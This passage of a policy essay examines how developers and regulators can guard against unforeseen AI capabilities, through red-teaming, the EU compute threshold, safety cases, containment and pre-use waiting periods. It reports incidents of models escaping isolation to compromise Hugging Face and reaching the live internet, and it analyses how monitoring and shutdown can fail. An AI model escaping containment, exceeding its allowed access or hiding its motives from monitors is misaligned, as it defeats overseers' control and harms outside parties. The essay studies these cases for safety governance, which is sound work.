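If a company trains a stronger model every four months and a public body needs a year to study each one, the company will have trained three more by the time the body finishes studying the first. Steinhardt's range rests on a few examples, but the problem arises whenever a review takes longer than the interval between models. His remedy was to think a decade ahead. That could have helped with hacking, which he named in 2021 as a capability that might appear suddenly, but people can't prepare specifically for a capability that no one has named.

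### Study before release, and rules based on size

Any safeguard for opaque models has to deal with capabilities that nobody has named in advance. Recommendation C8 in *Ethical Issues of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), by the French national committee for digital ethics (CNPEN), partly does this. It calls for developers to study a model's emergent behaviour before releasing it, possibly with an independent "red team" that tries to provoke harmful output, and to publish the results on release.

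A red team can explore without a list of capabilities, so C8 does not require anyone to have identified the danger beforehand. But the committee also expects unknown kinds of emergent behaviour to appear as more people use the models, so a small team working before release will miss some of them. The committee partly makes up for this by separately recommending that companies and public authorities be cautious about how fast they adopt such systems and keep assessing them. C8 also comes too late for anything that happens during training, and it does not specify which results should prevent a release.

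The European Union's AI Act has a trigger that applies earlier. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^25. With 120 billion parameters, it takes 1.08 × 10^25 and exceeds the threshold, although the two models may have almost the same capabilities. The threshold is crude, but a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, without knowing anything about the model's capabilities. It can therefore serve as a warning about capabilities nobody has named yet. It doesn't indicate which capabilities to look for, and a smaller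 model with a dangerous capability can fall below it, though the European Commission can designate such models individually.

Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act also have to make forecasts. They divide risks into tiers, usually by capability, and estimate when they will build a model above the highest tier they have reached. The Code lists four risks that they must always consider, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and they are also expected to look for others. But a forecast needs a named capability, so they cannot make one for a risk they have not yet found.

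In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law. Its processes apply to released models and "in some cases" to internal use, where a model might get around oversight. Like C8, the framework focuses mostly on models that already exist.

### A threshold that worked and failures that had no name

Developers also set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which they promise further precautions. OpenAI's internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets this threshold if, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to attack many well-defended systems through them, all without human direction.

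On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might be cyber-critical, a level at which OpenAI had committed to pausing development. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the evidence led to a two-week pause, the company's first pause in AI development over safety concerns. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The threshold worked as intended, but only because people had thought of this capability years earlier and decided how to recognise it.

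OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. Limited use inside the company exposed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had not caught. The model's persistence helped it solve hard open-ended problems, but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. These were failures of behaviour more than capabilities, but they show how van de Poel's conditions can work even when nobody has identified the danger in advance, because a small group of people used the model, noticed that something was wrong and were able to stop.

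An experiment can harm people who are not running it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested the cybersecurity capabilities of some models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the models to target it. Hugging Face had neither the chance to approve the experiment nor the chance to withdraw from it, though van de Poel would require both.

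### Safety cases and the September pause

A developer can try to ensure that a model does no damage whatever its capabilities, without listing the dangerous ones. The developer makes this argument in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. In a safety case, a developer can argue that a model lacks a certain capability, which requires naming it, or that the model cannot get out of its test environment and that people would notice if it did. The containment argument depends on the environment, which people built and can inspect, rather than on the model, which nobody fully understands.

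An incident on 20 September 2026 exposed the weakness of that argument. An AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI admitted that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

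Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI could in principle have stopped the run during that time, but it did not.

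On 18 November, OpenAI described its new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which separates research, use inside the company and release. During research, models train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate mechanism halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This is much faster than the previous two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only when somebody or something gives the order. If it again takes 15 minutes to notice a breach, those minutes will make up nearly all the delay.

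Several imperfect safeguards can still give good protection together. Suppose containment fails in 1 run out of 100, monitoring misses a tenth of the escapes, and the shutdown fails in a tenth of the cases that monitoring catches. If these failures are independent, then

chance of an unstopped escape = 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.0019

or about 1 in 500 runs. But over 1,000 runs the chance of at least one unstopped escape is 1 − 0.9981^1000, or about 85 per cent. The failures may not be independent either, since a model that is good at finding gaps in a network may also be good at finding gaps in the monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

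So containment works for capabilities that nobody has named, unless one of them is the ability to defeat containment. OpenAI acknowledges a related difficulty in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause. The paper calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new complexity emerges at each level of capability and makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

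### Waiting before using a new model

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law for developers of the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators working inside the companies, and it would limit how fast AI can improve AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it for its own AI research, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to the newsletter writer Parekh in *AI* (2026).

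Nobody has to name a capability before waiting for it to show itself. Whether it does depends on how much people use the model during the wait. Suppose a team of testers would run into some unlisted behaviour once every 100 days on average. The chance that they see it at least once in t days is

1 − e^(−t/100)

| Length of wait | One team | Ten teams working in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | 75% |
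| 60 days | 45% | More than 99% |
| 90 days | 59% | More than 99% |

Ten teams are more likely to see the behaviour in two weeks than one team is in three months. The length of the wait therefore matters less than the number of testers and whether they explore freely. If they only work through a list of known dangers, they may find nothing new even in 90 days. A wait that begins after training would also not have prevented the September incident, which happened during a training run.

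Gould and Bostock doubt that the wait would slow progress much. They added it to a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Researchers would lose little because they could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had written earlier that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and 126 days is about a third of a year. The delay estimates come from a single model of a process nobody has observed, and they don't cover what testers might discover during the wait.

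*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of regulatory capture, or shaping its industry's rules to suit itself. One could reasonably suspect the same of the new plan, because a large company can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a small one. The waiting period fits the charge less well, since it most burdens a company whose newest model is far ahead of its previous one. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, so the charge is a better reason for having a public body set the terms than for having no rule.

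### Whether to run the experiment at all

Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that developers can build it safely. He rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because he thinks careful training, testing and safeguards can make the risk very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

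Others at Anthropic made a similar case when OpenAI paused in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the sort of behaviour that might call for a pause. The company pointed to a 186-page risk report and said a pause was unnecessary as long as its measures held, The Next Web reports. The cases at OpenAI give this position some support, because people noticed the problem, stopped the work and improved their safeguards, which is how trial and error is meant to work.

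Developers can change the probability of disaster, as Amodei says, without knowing what it is. The September safety case was carefully argued, but it failed because one of its explicit assumptions did not hold. Anthropic's models had also broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Outsiders cannot easily rely on the promise to stop unless they know what evidence would trigger it.

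Jonas would go further, because he thought it irresponsible to weigh probabilities when the stakes are this high and wanted people to make sure the worst case never happens. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all research on powerful technologies, and it leaves out the harm people may suffer if a cure or a defence never arrives. It also works only if stopping one experiment prevents the worst case, which is doubtful if a less careful rival would run it anyway.

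Jonas's advice is more persuasive for experiments whose failures cannot be undone. Trial and error requires that people survive the error and have time to correct it. OpenAI could recover from an agent that reached a public chatbot. It might not have been able to repair the damage if a more capable model had spent two and a half hours attacking hospitals or power grids. The decision to run an experiment should depend mostly on how much irreversible damage the model could do before people notice and stop it.

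Even without predicting a model's capabilities, developers can shorten the time they need to detect and stop an escape, and they can stage escapes to test their alarms and shutdowns. They can also limit the damage by keeping the model away from real systems and by increasing its size and access in steps. But how quickly an escaped model could do damage depends on its capabilities, including those nobody has found yet. Developers can estimate this for a model only slightly more capable than one already studied closely. For a much larger step, nobody has a basis for the estimate, and the stronger case is against running the experiment.
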